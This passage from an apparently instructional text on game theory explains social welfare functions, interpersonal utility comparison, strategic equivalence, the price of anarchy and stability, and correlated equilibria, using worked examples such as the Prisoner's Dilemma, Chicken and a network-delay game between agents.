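Which outcome has the highest product depends on the baseline, which was 0 for both drivers in the table. Suppose that without an agreement A would get −2 and B would still get 0. Mutual swerving then scores 5 × 3 = 15, but the outcome in which only A swerves scores 3 × 6 = 18. The product now favors the outcome that is worse for A, only because A would do worse without an agreement. The formula must also be restricted to outcomes in which nobody falls below the baseline, because otherwise two losses of 2 would multiply to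 4 and look like an improvement.

Defenders of the Nash product can reply that Nash was asking what bargainers would reasonably agree to, and that a party with a poor fallback has to settle for less. Someone who wants to judge fairness can choose a different baseline, such as an equal one for all, but that choice is a moral judgment because the formula does not determine the baseline.

Economists often treat the three functions as points on a single scale. They add up r¹⁻ᵃ / (1 − a) for all parties, where r is a party's payoff and must be positive. A higher a means more concern for inequality. At a = 0 this is the ordinary sum. At a = 1, log r replaces the formula, and the ranking matches that of the product with a baseline of 0. As a grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin. At a = ½, the function ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of the payoffs, which is 3.46 when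 both drivers swerve and 3.45 when only one does. A fairly mild concern for inequality is therefore enough to reverse the sum's ranking of these two outcomes.

### Fairness before and after a coin flip

Nash let the parties bargain over lotteries and multiplied their expected gains. By this measure, tossing a coin to decide which driver swerves scores 3.5 × 3.5, or 12.25, which is higher than the score for mutual swerving. The ranking therefore depends on whether we apply the welfare function to the players' expected payoffs or to the payoffs they end up with.

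In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to spend the evening together, but each prefers a different venue. If both choose the first venue, they get 2 and 1. If both choose the second, they get 1 and 2. If they choose different venues, both get 0. Meeting at either venue gives a sum of 3, a minimum of 1 and a product of 2, so all three measures rate the two meetings equally. If the players flip a coin to choose the venue, each has an expected payoff of 1.5, which seems fairer than always going to the first, although one player still ends up with 2 and the other with 1 after any flip.

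The players need to act on the same coin flip. In the game's mixed-strategy equilibrium, each independently chooses its favorite venue with probability two thirds. They miss each other more than half the time, and each has an expected payoff of two thirds. These payoffs are equal, but lower than what the less favored player gets when both always go to the same venue.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used an example with the same structure against Harsanyi. One arrangement always gives A a payoff of 1 and B a payoff of 0. The other uses a coin flip to choose who gets the 1. The expected sum is 1 under both, so they are equally good by that measure. Diamond thought the coin flip was clearly better because it gives B a "fair shake". He concluded that society's ranking need not follow expected utility, which means giving up premise 2 of the theorem. Mongin and Pivato cite a similar example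 from Mark Machina, in which a mother with one present and two children would rather flip a coin than choose a child herself.

Harsanyi answered that society should meet ordinary standards of rationality, but Sen pointed out that Diamond had questioned exactly those standards. Harsanyi also argued that A and B have already had an equal chance of being the favored party, because chance decided who would be A and who would be B in what he called the "great lottery of life". Simon Grant and colleagues reject the comparison, since a lottery over who one will be need not obey the same rules as a lottery over what will happen. Harsanyi's argument is also hard to accept when two companies' programs meet every day at the first company's favorite venue, because the second company would find little consolation in the fact that it might have been the first.

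Mongin and Pivato show that Diamond's example is awkward for egalitarians too. If the coin in Battle of the Sexes comes up heads, the players go to the first venue, as they would have done without a coin. If it comes up tails, the payoffs are reversed, which is equally good if the players are treated alike. Neither result is better than the fixed venue, so it is hard to see how the coin could be. The minimum of the final payoffs is 1 in every case, so it gives no reason to flip. Someone who prefers the coin has to look at expected payoffs, whose minimum is 1.5 with the coin and 1 without.

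However, considering only expected payoffs can lead to very unequal results. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico compare a guaranteed payoff of 3 for A and 1 for B with a coin flip between (4, 0) and (0, 4), the two outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player exploits the other. The coin flip is more equal beforehand, because both players have an expected payoff of 2, but one of them always ends up with nothing. Adler and Sanchirico give priority to equality in the final result.

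A compromise is to count both, for example by giving half the weight to the minimum of the expected payoffs and half to the average minimum of the final payoffs. The coin in Battle of the Sexes then scores 1.25, the fixed venue scores 1, and a certain 1.5 for each player would score 1.5. This ordering matches most people's intuitions, but Marc Fleurbaey has observed that such averages can have the faults of both parts. They may rank a lottery below one that gives a worse result however the coin falls, or below one that everyone likes less. For a matrix game played once, it is simplest to state whether the welfare figure refers to expected or final payoffs. The choice makes no difference for the sum, since the expected sum always equals the sum of the expected payoffs.

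### Which games count as dilemmas

The choice of function also affects which games need fixing. The four conditions for a social dilemma given earlier refer only to R, S, T and P. Willis and colleagues use a definition that refers to welfare directly. Each player's cooperation must raise welfare whatever the others do, each player must sometimes gain by defecting, and everyone must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here is how welfare changes with the number of cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Chicken game from the beginning of this section:

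| Game and function | No cooperators | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, sum | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, minimum | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Chicken (T = 6, S = 1), sum | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Chicken (T = 6, S = 1), minimum | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Under the minimum, a player who cooperates alone in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers welfare from 1 to 0, so the game is no longer a dilemma, as Willis and colleagues point out. Neither is the Stag Hunt. With the payoffs used here, the Stag Hunt also narrowly fails to be a dilemma under the sum, because a lone cooperator leaves the sum at 2. Chicken remains a dilemma under the minimum, but with the payoffs in the table it is not one under the sum, because the second cooperator reduces the sum from 7 to 6.

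An egalitarian still prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since it raises the minimum payoff from 1 to 3. But the choice of welfare measure changes how a designer should judge partial success. If a new incentive leads only one of the two agents to cooperate, it achieves half the possible gain in the sum but lowers the minimum.

### Reporting equality alongside the sum

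Researchers who train groups of learning agents often avoid choosing a single function and report two numbers instead. One is efficiency, the sum of the agents' rewards, sometimes divided by the number of time steps. The other is a measure of equality, commonly 1 minus the Gini coefficient. To calculate the coefficient, they take the difference between every ordered pair of rewards, ignore the signs, add the differences up and divide by 2n times the total reward:

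G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ rᵢ).

If both agents get 3, G is 0 and equality is 1. If they get 4 and 0, the differences add up to 8 and the divisor is 2 × 2 × 4 = 16, so G and equality are both 0.5. This is the most unequal result possible for two agents with no negative rewards. The measure is undefined when the total reward is zero, and it is hard to interpret when some rewards are negative.

Neither the sum of payoffs nor their equality is enough by itself. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma are both perfectly equal, but the sum is three times as high under cooperation. The sum, in turn, can fail to show differences in equality between training methods. Willis and colleagues cite work by Kevin McKee and others, who trained groups of agents with uniform or mixed social preferences and found some evidence that payoffs were more equal in the mixed groups.

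Researchers could combine the two numbers, but they would then have to decide how much total reward to give up for more equality, whereas reporting the numbers separately lets readers decide. Sen suggested multiplying average income by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. With two agents, this equals (3 × the lower payoff + the higher payoff) / 4, which Mongin and Pivato list as the two-person Gini welfare function. The worse-off agent's payoff counts three times as much as the other's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection and one-sided exploitation then both score 1, and many people would dispute that they are equally good.

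The distinction between fairness before and after a lottery also matters when researchers average over many games. Suppose two agents play Battle of the Sexes a thousand times and meet at each venue in half the games. If the researcher averages each agent's payoffs first, both have 1.5 and equality is 1. If the researcher calculates equality for each game and then averages, the result is 0.83. Two groups could therefore publish different equality scores for identical behaviour, so researchers should report whether they averaged the payoffs or calculated equality first.

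## When the payoffs of different agents can be compared and added

When we add A's payoff to B's, we assume that one unit is worth the same to both. This was easy to accept for the network programs, because both payoffs came from delays in milliseconds. But a payoff table often records only what each agent would choose, which doesn't give us a common unit. If A maximizes its expected payoff, we can multiply all its payoffs by any positive number, or add any constant to them, and A will still make the same choices, even between lotteries. Payoffs of 30, 0, 40 and 10 describe A's choices just as well as 3, 0, 4 and 1.

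Economists have long disagreed about whether anything else could supply the unit. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts that Harsanyi argued the opposite in 1955.

### What each kind of payoff permits

Ordinal payoffs show only how an agent ranks the outcomes, so any change that keeps the order makes no difference. Rankings alone are not enough to predict what an agent will do under uncertainty. In the standard Chicken game, raising T from 3.5 to 5 keeps every ranking, but it lowers the probability of the other driver swerving above which driving on is the better choice from two thirds to one third.

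Ordinal payoffs also contain too little information for judging welfare. Arrow studied methods for turning individual rankings of three or more outcomes into a social ranking. He required a method to work for all possible individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two outcomes using only how individuals rank those two. He proved that the only methods that meet these requirements copy one individual's ranking, whatever everyone else prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen and others concluded that social decisions need richer information than ordinal preferences. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) likewise call using richer information the most promising escape from Arrow's result.

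Cardinal payoffs also measure how strong each party's preferences are. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A's step from 0 to 3 is three times as large as its step from 3 to 4, and this ratio stays the same if we change the unit or zero point of A's payoffs. Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds with cardinal payoffs if we cannot compare A's steps with B's.

A welfare function should rank outcomes in the same way whichever of several equally good descriptions we use. This requirement limits the choice of function:

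| What the payoffs express | Harmless changes | What still gives a stable ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Each party's ranking | Any order-preserving change, separately for each party | Only the Pareto test |
| Strength of preference, no comparison | A separate unit and zero for each party | Product of gains over a baseline |
| Strength of preference, common unit | One unit for all, separate zeros | Sum |
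| Strength of preference, common unit and zero | One unit and one zero for all | Sum, minimum, leximin |

The sum depends on whether A's gain is larger than B's loss, regardless of which of them is worse off. The minimum and leximin would need only comparable levels, because they depend on who is worse off and not on the size of the gap. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers formalized this difference in 1977 by deriving the sum and leximin from two lists of conditions that differ only in which comparisons between people are allowed.

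The product avoids the impossibility in Arrow's theorem by relaxing his last condition. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) let the ranking of two outcomes depend on a third, the baseline. Without a baseline, the product's ranking can change when the same amount is added to every payoff. In the Chicken game with a temptation of 6, the product ranks mutual swerving above one-sided swerving, by 9 (3 × 3) to 6 (1 × 6). If we add 10 to every payoff, one-sided swerving ranks higher, by 176 (11 × 16) to 169 (13 × 13). Gains over a baseline stay the same, because the baseline also rises by 10.

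A baseline also widens the choice of welfare measures when payoffs share a common unit. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that a planner may then give any weight to inequality, from none, by adding up the agents' gains over the baseline, to the maximum, by counting only the smallest gain.

### Multiplying one player's payoffs by 10

We saw earlier that the sum can favor exploitation if one agent's rewards are on a larger scale. Here is the Prisoner's Dilemma with all of A's payoffs multiplied by 10, and with mutual defection as the baseline:

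| Who cooperates | Payoffs of A and B | Sum | Gains over the baseline | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30, 3 | 33 | 20, 2 | 40 |
| Only A | 0, 4 | 4 | −10, 3 | not allowed |
| Only B | 40, 0 | 40 | 30, −1 | not allowed |
| Neither | 10, 1 | 11 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Defection is still dominant for both players, but the sum is now highest when A exploits B instead of when both cooperate. Mutual cooperation still has the highest product because it is the only outcome in which both players gain over the baseline. That product rises from 4 to 40, but the ranking of the products and the ratios between them stay the same.

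*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) points out that rescaling can also distort comparisons based on the minimum payoff, because a different agent may become the worst-off. In the Chicken game with a temptation of 6, mutual swerving had the highest minimum payoff. If we multiply A's payoffs by 10, A and B get 30 and 3 when both swerve and 10 and 6 when only A swerves, so the outcome in which only A swerves now has the highest minimum.

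The size of a welfare loss is just as sensitive to how payoffs are scaled. In an example from Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, tripling one player's payoffs doesn't change the equilibrium, but it raises the ratio of the best sum of payoffs to the equilibrium sum from 1.5 to 1.625. The corresponding ratio for the product of payoffs stays at 2.25.

### Adding a payoff that depends only on the other player

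Now return to the original Prisoner's Dilemma and give each player an extra 3 whenever the other one defects:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each player still gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. But the total payoff is now 6 if both cooperate, 7 if one defects and 8 if both defect. Mutual defection, which had the lowest total in the original game, now has the highest.

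Changing the units would not fix this. Mutual defection is now at least as good for each player as any other outcome, so the Pareto test also gives the opposite result. The two games differ in their externality, the effect of one player's action on the other's payoff. In the original game, B's defection lowers A's payoff by 3 (from 3 to 0, or from 4 to 1), but here it does not lower A's payoff at all. A cannot choose B's action, so this loss does not influence what A does.

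The same thing can happen in any matrix game. Two games with the same players and actions are strategically equivalent if, for each player i,

uᵢ′(s) = uᵢ(s) + dᵢ(s₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ and uᵢ′ are the player's payoffs in the two games, s is the combination of all players' actions, and s₋ᵢ is the actions of everyone except i. When player i compares two of its own actions, s₋ᵢ is the same on both sides of the comparison, so dᵢ cancels. It also cancels from expected payoffs when the others choose at random. Strategically equivalent games therefore have the same dominant actions and the same Nash equilibria, pure and mixed.

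Their sums differ by d₁ + … + dₙ, which can be as large as we like. We can make any outcome the welfare optimum by giving each player a bonus whenever the next player takes its part in that outcome, with bonuses large enough to outweigh all the original payoffs. These bonuses change nobody's incentives. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) prove a related result in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*. Every game with a pure-strategy equilibrium is strategically equivalent to one whose pure-strategy equilibria are exactly its Pareto-optimal outcomes.

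Someone who sees only the agents' actions therefore cannot tell whether they are stuck in a dilemma or have reached the best possible outcome. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an outside observer of strategically equivalent games.

Watching the agents learn would not help, because the simple learners described earlier respond only to the difference between the expected payoffs of their two actions and would take the same steps in both games. Multiplying A's payoffs by 10 would make A's steps ten times as large, but so would a learning rate ten times as high. This difference in speed can matter in the Stag Hunt. If A starts out likely to hunt stag and B starts out unlikely to, A moves towards hare and B towards stag, and which of them learns faster can determine where both end up. Piliouras and colleagues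 therefore distinguish between two kinds of multiplier. Games that differ by a multiplier common to all players have the same learning paths, while games that differ by a separate multiplier for each player are only certain to have the same equilibria.

### Separating incentives from the rest of the payoff

Candogan and colleagues split every game into a strategic part, which affects incentives, and a nonstrategic part, which doesn't. For each combination of the other players' actions, the nonstrategic part is the average of a player's payoffs over its own actions. The strategic part is what remains after subtracting that average from the payoffs.

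In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A gets 3 or 4 if B cooperates, with an average of 3.5, and 0 or 1 if B defects, with an average of 0.5. Subtracting the average leaves −0.5 for cooperating and +0.5 for defecting in both cases. Adding up each part over the two players gives:

| Who cooperates | Strategic part, both games | Nonstrategic part, original game | Nonstrategic part, after adding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
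| Both | −1 | 7 | 7 |
| One | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Mutual defection is the best outcome if only the strategic part of the payoffs is counted. Cooperation is better only because of the nonstrategic part, which a self-interested learner never responds to.

Candogan and colleagues divide the strategic part further into a potential component and a harmonic component. In the potential component, a single function rises whenever any player improves its own payoff. In the harmonic component, the players' interests conflict and their improvements form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no harmonic component. Its potential function is the number of defectors, so each player that follows its own incentive moves the pair closer to mutual defection.

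*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) makes the split differently, using zero-sum and common-interest games, again with a separate non-strategic component. The size of that component depends partly on convention. *Decomposition of games* (2019) considers games that list the same action more than once. If the Prisoner's Dilemma listed defection twice for A, A's average payoff when B cooperates would be 3.67 instead of 3.5, although A's real options would be the same.

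We could learn the missing part from behaviour only by giving the agents a different choice. For example, if A could pay B to cooperate, A would pay up to 3 in the original game and nothing in the altered one.

### Finding a common scale for artificial agents

Developers choose the numbers in an artificial agent's reward and often rescale them to make training more stable. The size of a reward may therefore have little to do with how much the principal has at stake.

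Sourbut and colleagues met this problem when they compared agents' preferences with those of their principals. They first standardize each set of payoffs by subtracting a constant and dividing by a measure of size, and they acknowledge that there are many ways to choose both. Standardizing is harmless for checking whether an agent wants what its principal wants. But when they measure alignment among agents, they weight each agent by the original size of its payoffs, which assumes that these sizes can be compared between agents.

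One way to give payoffs a common unit is to express them all in money. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines utilities as comparable if there is a good such that t more units of it raise anyone's utility by exactly t. If people's preferences differ too much, it may be impossible to assign utilities that meet this condition.

Suppose that in the network game each millisecond of delay costs company A €10 and company B €1. The table with A's payoffs multiplied by 10 is then correct in euros, and the outcome in which A exploits B creates the most value. Compared with mutual cooperation, A gains €10 and B loses €3, so A could pay B €5 and both would be better off. If instead a millisecond costs both companies the same, and the factor of 10 is only a developer's choice of reward scale, A's gain is too small to compensate B. The same payoff table can therefore lead to opposite recommendations,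 depending on where its numbers came from.

Money also has limits as a measure. Transport planners use a "value of time" to convert minutes saved into money, but Shilov, He and colleagues note that comfort, crowding and perceived safety are hard to price. Adding payoffs in euros gives more weight to whoever can afford to pay more.

A designer can instead rescale each agent's payoffs to a fixed range, with its worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. This undoes any multiplication of the payoffs, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma mutual cooperation totals 1.5 and exploitation totals 1, whatever the original units. The method assumes that the gap between the worst and best outcomes matters equally to every party, which would be wrong for the companies with costs of €10 and €1.

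Rescaling each agent's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 also makes the result depend on outcomes that never occur. Suppose A has a third action, shutting down its own network, that would always give it −36, while B's payoffs stay between 0 and 4. A would never take this action, but its payoffs now range from −36 to 4, so a payoff of 3 becomes 0.975 for A and a payoff of 0 becomes 0.9. Mutual cooperation then scores 0.975 + 0.75, or 1.725, while B's exploitation of A scores 0.9 + 1, or 1.9, and becomes the welfare optimum.

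The product of gains needs no common unit, but it needs a fallback that everyone accepts as the starting point. For traffic, Shilov, He and colleagues use the cost at which a traveler would give up the trip and measure savings from there. The product cannot reflect that one company loses ten times as much per millisecond as another, because it treats such differences as differences in units. Shilov, He and colleagues evaluated tolls on a model of Zurich's road network and found that the same tolls could look substantially more or less efficient depending on what they assumed about comparability.

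### What an agent could gain by misreporting

Each of these methods relies on numbers that a developer or its agent may have to supply, and each gives them a different reason to lie. If the designer simply adds up the reported payoffs, A can multiply its own by 10. The designer will then choose the outcome in which A exploits B, and A will get 4 instead of 3. Nobody could detect the lie from A's play, because an agent whose payoffs really were 10 times as large would play the same way.

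Rescaling payoffs to a fixed range prevents A from gaining by multiplying its reported payoffs, but A can still misreport those between its lowest and highest. In the Chicken game with a temptation of 6, the two outcomes in which one driver swerves tie at 1.17, and mutual swerving scores 1. If A claims that swerving alone is as bad for it as a crash, the outcome in which A swerves alone drops to 1. The designer will then have B swerve, which gives A 6. If B lies in the same way as well, all three outcomes score 1 and the designer has no basis for choosing between them.

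With the product, an agent gains by exaggerating its baseline. With the true baselines of 0, mutual swerving has the highest product. If A claims a baseline of 2, mutual swerving scores 1 × 3 = 3, but B swerving alone scores 4 × 1 = 4, so A's payoff rises from 3 to 6. A designer could guard against this by using a baseline the designer can observe and value independently, such as the profit a company made before it deployed the agent.

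When payoffs are in money, a designer can also charge each agent for the loss that its report causes the others. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed this method. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the designer ignored A's report, it would pick the outcome that gives B 4. If A reports honestly, the designer picks mutual cooperation, which gives B 3, so A pays 1 and keeps 2. If A inflates its report by 10, B gets 0, so A pays 4 and keeps nothing. The charge removes the reason to exaggerate, but only for agents whose principals can pay it. The designer must still assume that a euro is worth the same to each principal.

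## Calculating social welfare in the standard games

Once the payoffs share a unit, we can calculate welfare in a matrix game by adding up the payoffs in each cell. We then compare the highest total with the totals at the equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest total is 6 and the only equilibrium has a total of 2, so self-interested play leaves the players' combined payoff 4 below the maximum.

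If the players randomize, we weight each total by the probability of its cell. Suppose one player cooperates with probability p and the other, independently, with probability q. Expected welfare is then

W = 2R·pq + (T + S)[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] + 2P(1 − p)(1 − q).

The three terms cover two cooperators, one and none. Because W is an average of the totals in the table, no choice of p and q can lift it above the highest of them. Multiplying out the brackets gives a more useful form:

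W = 2P + (T + S − 2P)(p + q) + 2(fear − greed)pq.

The last term shows whether one player's cooperation is worth more or less when the other cooperates too. With the payoffs used here, the formula becomes:

- Prisoner's Dilemma: W = 2 + 2p + 2q
- Chicken: W = 2 + 3.5(p + q) − 3pq
- Stag Hunt: W = 2 + 4pq

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, fear equals greed, so the last term is zero and each cooperator adds 2 to social welfare whatever the other player does. In Chicken, the first driver to swerve adds 3.5 and the second adds only 0.5. In the Stag Hunt, the first stag hunter adds nothing and the second adds 4.

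### The totals, game by game

In Chicken, the drivers' total payoff is 6 when both swerve, 5.5 when only one does, and 2 when they crash. Each of the two pure-strategy equilibria has one driver swerving, so welfare there is 5.5. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Both swerve with probability 4/9, exactly one swerves with probability 4/9, and they crash with probability 1/9, so expected welfare is (4 × 6 + 4 × 5.5 + 2) / 9, or about 5.33. Welfare in every equilibrium is therefore close to the maximum of 6.

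In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag together is an equilibrium and gives the highest total welfare, 6. Hunting hare together is also an equilibrium, with a total of 2. If each hunter chooses stag half the time, all four outcomes are equally likely and expected welfare is 3.

In Battle of the Sexes, both pure-strategy equilibria reach the optimum of 3. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, the players meet only four times in nine and otherwise get nothing, so expected welfare falls to 1.33.

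In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player wins 1 from the second, and if they differ, the second wins 1 from the first. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. The payoffs in every cell add up to 0, so all outcomes have the same welfare, and a designer cannot raise it by changing how the players choose.

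The same steps work with more players. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a public goods game with three players. The payoffs fit a rule in which each player has 1 unit to keep or contribute, every contributed unit grows by half, and the three players share the result equally.

| Contributors | Payoff of a contributor | Payoff of a non-contributor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
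| 0 | – | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | – | 4.5 |

A contributor gives up 1 and gets back 0.5, so keeping the unit is the dominant strategy. The other two players gain 0.5 each, so every contribution raises the total by 0.5. The total is highest, at 4.5, when all three players contribute, and it is 3 in the only equilibrium, where none of them do.

Tewolde and colleagues also include the Traveler's Dilemma, a game with four actions. Each of two players names a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. If both name $5, they receive $10 in total. But a player who names $4 against $5 receives $6, and players have the same reason to undercut at every price above $2. The only equilibrium is for both to name $2, which gives them $4 in total.

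### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

We can summarize such comparisons by dividing the optimal welfare by the welfare of an equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, the price of anarchy uses the worst one and the price of stability uses the best. A ratio of 1 means that the equilibrium achieves the optimal welfare.

The first of these ratios comes from computer science. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of a 1999 conference paper, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) asked how much performance the internet loses because nobody coordinates its users. They first called their measure the "coordination ratio", and Papadimitriou used its present name in a 2001 paper.

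In the simplest case studied by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, two agents each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links, and the delay on a link equals the traffic on it. The social cost is the expected delay on the busier link. The best arrangement is one agent per link, with a cost of 1. Another equilibrium is for both agents to choose a link at random. They then pick the same link half the time, so the expected cost is 1.5. Because these are costs rather than payoffs, the ratio is the equilibrium cost divided by the optimal cost, which here is 1.5. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that with two identical links this ratio never exceeds 1.5, however many agents there are.

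Their measure was the load on the busiest link rather than the sum of the delays, a choice that matters a great deal when there are many links. In equilibrium, each agent's expected delay is always less than twice the optimum, but the expected load on the busiest link, relative to the optimum, can grow without limit as links are added. A price of anarchy therefore means little unless we know which welfare function was used to calculate it.

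Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues named the price of stability in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, first presented in 2004. They imagined a network protocol that proposes a solution, which each user can accept or abandon. The best equilibrium is then the best solution the protocol can propose that no user will abandon.

Suppose two users can share a connection that costs 1 or another that costs 2, and users of the same connection split its cost. If both use the expensive one, each pays 1. A user who switched alone would also pay 1, so neither has a reason to move. This equilibrium costs twice the minimum, but a protocol could direct both users to the cheap connection, and both would accept. The price of anarchy is 2 and the price of stability is 1.

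Proposing the lowest-cost outcome doesn't always work, because a user may do better by leaving it. Suppose two users can share a connection that costs 1.1, or use private alternatives that cost 1 for the first user and 0.5 for the second. Sharing would cost each user 0.55, so the second leaves. The first would then pay the full 1.1, so it leaves too. Together they spend 1.5 instead of 1.1, and no other outcome is stable. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that with k users in such a game, the price of stability is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For 100 users this bound is about 5.2, whereas the price of anarchy can be as high as 100.

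Here are both ratios for the games above:

| Game | Welfare optimum | Welfare in equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Chicken | 6 | 5.5 (pure), 5.33 (mixed) | 1.13 | 1.09 |
| Stag Hunt | 6 | 6 and 2 (pure), 3 (mixed) | 3 | 1 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 3 | 3 (pure), 1.33 (mixed) | 2.25 | 1 |
| Matching Pennies | 0 | 0 (mixed) | undefined | undefined |
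| Public goods, three players | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt have the same price of anarchy but need different remedies. In the Stag Hunt, a designer only has to convince each hunter that the other will hunt stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, advice doesn't help because the game has no better equilibrium to recommend, so the designer has to change the game.

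Some researchers count only pure-strategy equilibria, as Shilov, He and colleagues do for traffic. Doing so lowers the price of anarchy in Battle of the Sexes from 2.25 to 1. One argument for this approach is that mixed-strategy equilibria are typically unstable in a broad class of games that includes Battle of the Sexes, as Piliouras and colleagues prove, so a small disturbance can move the players away from them.

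The figures also depend on the payoffs chosen for each game. Baumann and colleagues first introduce Chicken with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0 for R, S, T and P, then switch to the payoffs used here. With the earlier payoffs, the mixed-strategy equilibrium has a total of 4 and the price of anarchy is 1.5 instead of 1.13. Their first Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1, has a price of anarchy of 4.

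### What adding a constant does to the ratio

A more serious weakness is that the ratio depends on where we put zero. If we add a constant c to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players have the same incentives as before, and cooperation still adds 4 to the total. But the price of anarchy becomes

(6 + 2c) / (2 + 2c).

| c | Optimum | Equilibrium | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 21 |
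| 0 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 24 | 20 | 1.2 |

Depending on c, the ratio can make the welfare loss in the same dilemma look very large or negligible. At c = −1, the equilibrium total is zero and the ratio is undefined. For lower values of c, the ratio is no longer a sensible measure.

We chose the zero point when we subtracted each network delay from 4. Subtracting from 5 would have been just as reasonable, and the price of anarchy would have been 2 instead of 3. Using the delays themselves, we divide 6 milliseconds by 2 milliseconds and also get 3, but only by coincidence.

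Even with real measurements, the ratio can depend on what is included in the total. Shilov, He and colleagues describe drivers who must all take the same access road before their routes divide. The time on that road affects no one's choice, but including it in the total brings the ratio closer to 1. In the network example, if all packets first crossed a link with a fixed delay of 10 milliseconds, the total delay would be 26 in equilibrium and 22 at the optimum, a ratio of 1.18. An engineer could make the incentives look almost harmless by measuring a longer stretch of the network.

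Piliouras and colleagues show that even general guarantees depend on such details. In a congestion game, agents choose among shared resources that get slower as more agents use them. If the delay with x agents is ax + b, and neither a nor b is negative, the price of anarchy is at most 2.5. A machine that takes 1 second per task and needs 1 second to reset between tasks has a delay of 2x − 1. This delay is positive for one or more agents, but b is −1, so the guarantee doesn't apply. They prove that the price of anarchy has no upper limit if b can be negative, even for two agents with two strategies each and delays that are always positive.

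One partial solution is to allow only non-negative payoffs, as *On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) does for its ratios. This excludes c = −0.9, which would give a lone cooperator a negative payoff, but it doesn't help us choose between c = 0 and c = 9.

Another option is to report the loss itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the loss is 4 for every value of c, but the number changes if we switch from milliseconds to seconds. Dividing the loss by the range of possible payoffs, as Sourbut and colleagues do, also makes the result independent of the unit, but then outcomes that never occur can affect it.

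Shilov, He and colleagues instead measure each agent's gain relative to the payoff at which it would withdraw. Suppose each company would disconnect its program if the delay reached 5 milliseconds, which corresponds to a payoff of −1. Mutual cooperation then gives each a gain of 4 and mutual defection a gain of 2, so the ratio is 2. If the companies would disconnect only at 13 milliseconds, the gains are 12 and 10 and the ratio is 1.2. The ratio still varies with how much delay the companies would tolerate, but no longer with the constant we add to the payoffs.

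If the agents' payoffs have no common unit either, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani use the product of the gains instead of the sum. With withdrawal at 5 milliseconds, the product is 16 under mutual cooperation and 4 under mutual defection, a ratio of 4. A product of two gains exaggerates differences compared with a sum, so this ratio is not directly comparable with the ratio of 2 above.

For a single game, reporting both the optimal and equilibrium welfare totals is usually clearest. Their ratio is most useful for proving limits that hold across a class of games, provided the payoff scale has a meaningful zero.

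### How a shared signal can raise welfare

So far, players who randomize have done so independently. A trusted outsider could instead draw an outcome at random and tell each player which action to take. The outsider can't force anyone to obey. If obeying is best for each player whenever the others obey, the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

In symbols, let μ(s) be the probability that the outsider draws the combination of actions s. For every player i, every recommended action sᵢ and every alternative tᵢ, it must be true that

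Σ μ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all possible actions of the other players. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but some other arrangements do too.

In Chicken, the outsider could be a traffic light that sends one driver ahead and stops the other. Neither driver gains by disobeying it, and if it sends each ahead half the time, each has an expected payoff of 2.75. The total is 5.5, the same as in each of the two pure-strategy equilibria. To raise the total, the outsider must sometimes tell both drivers to swerve.

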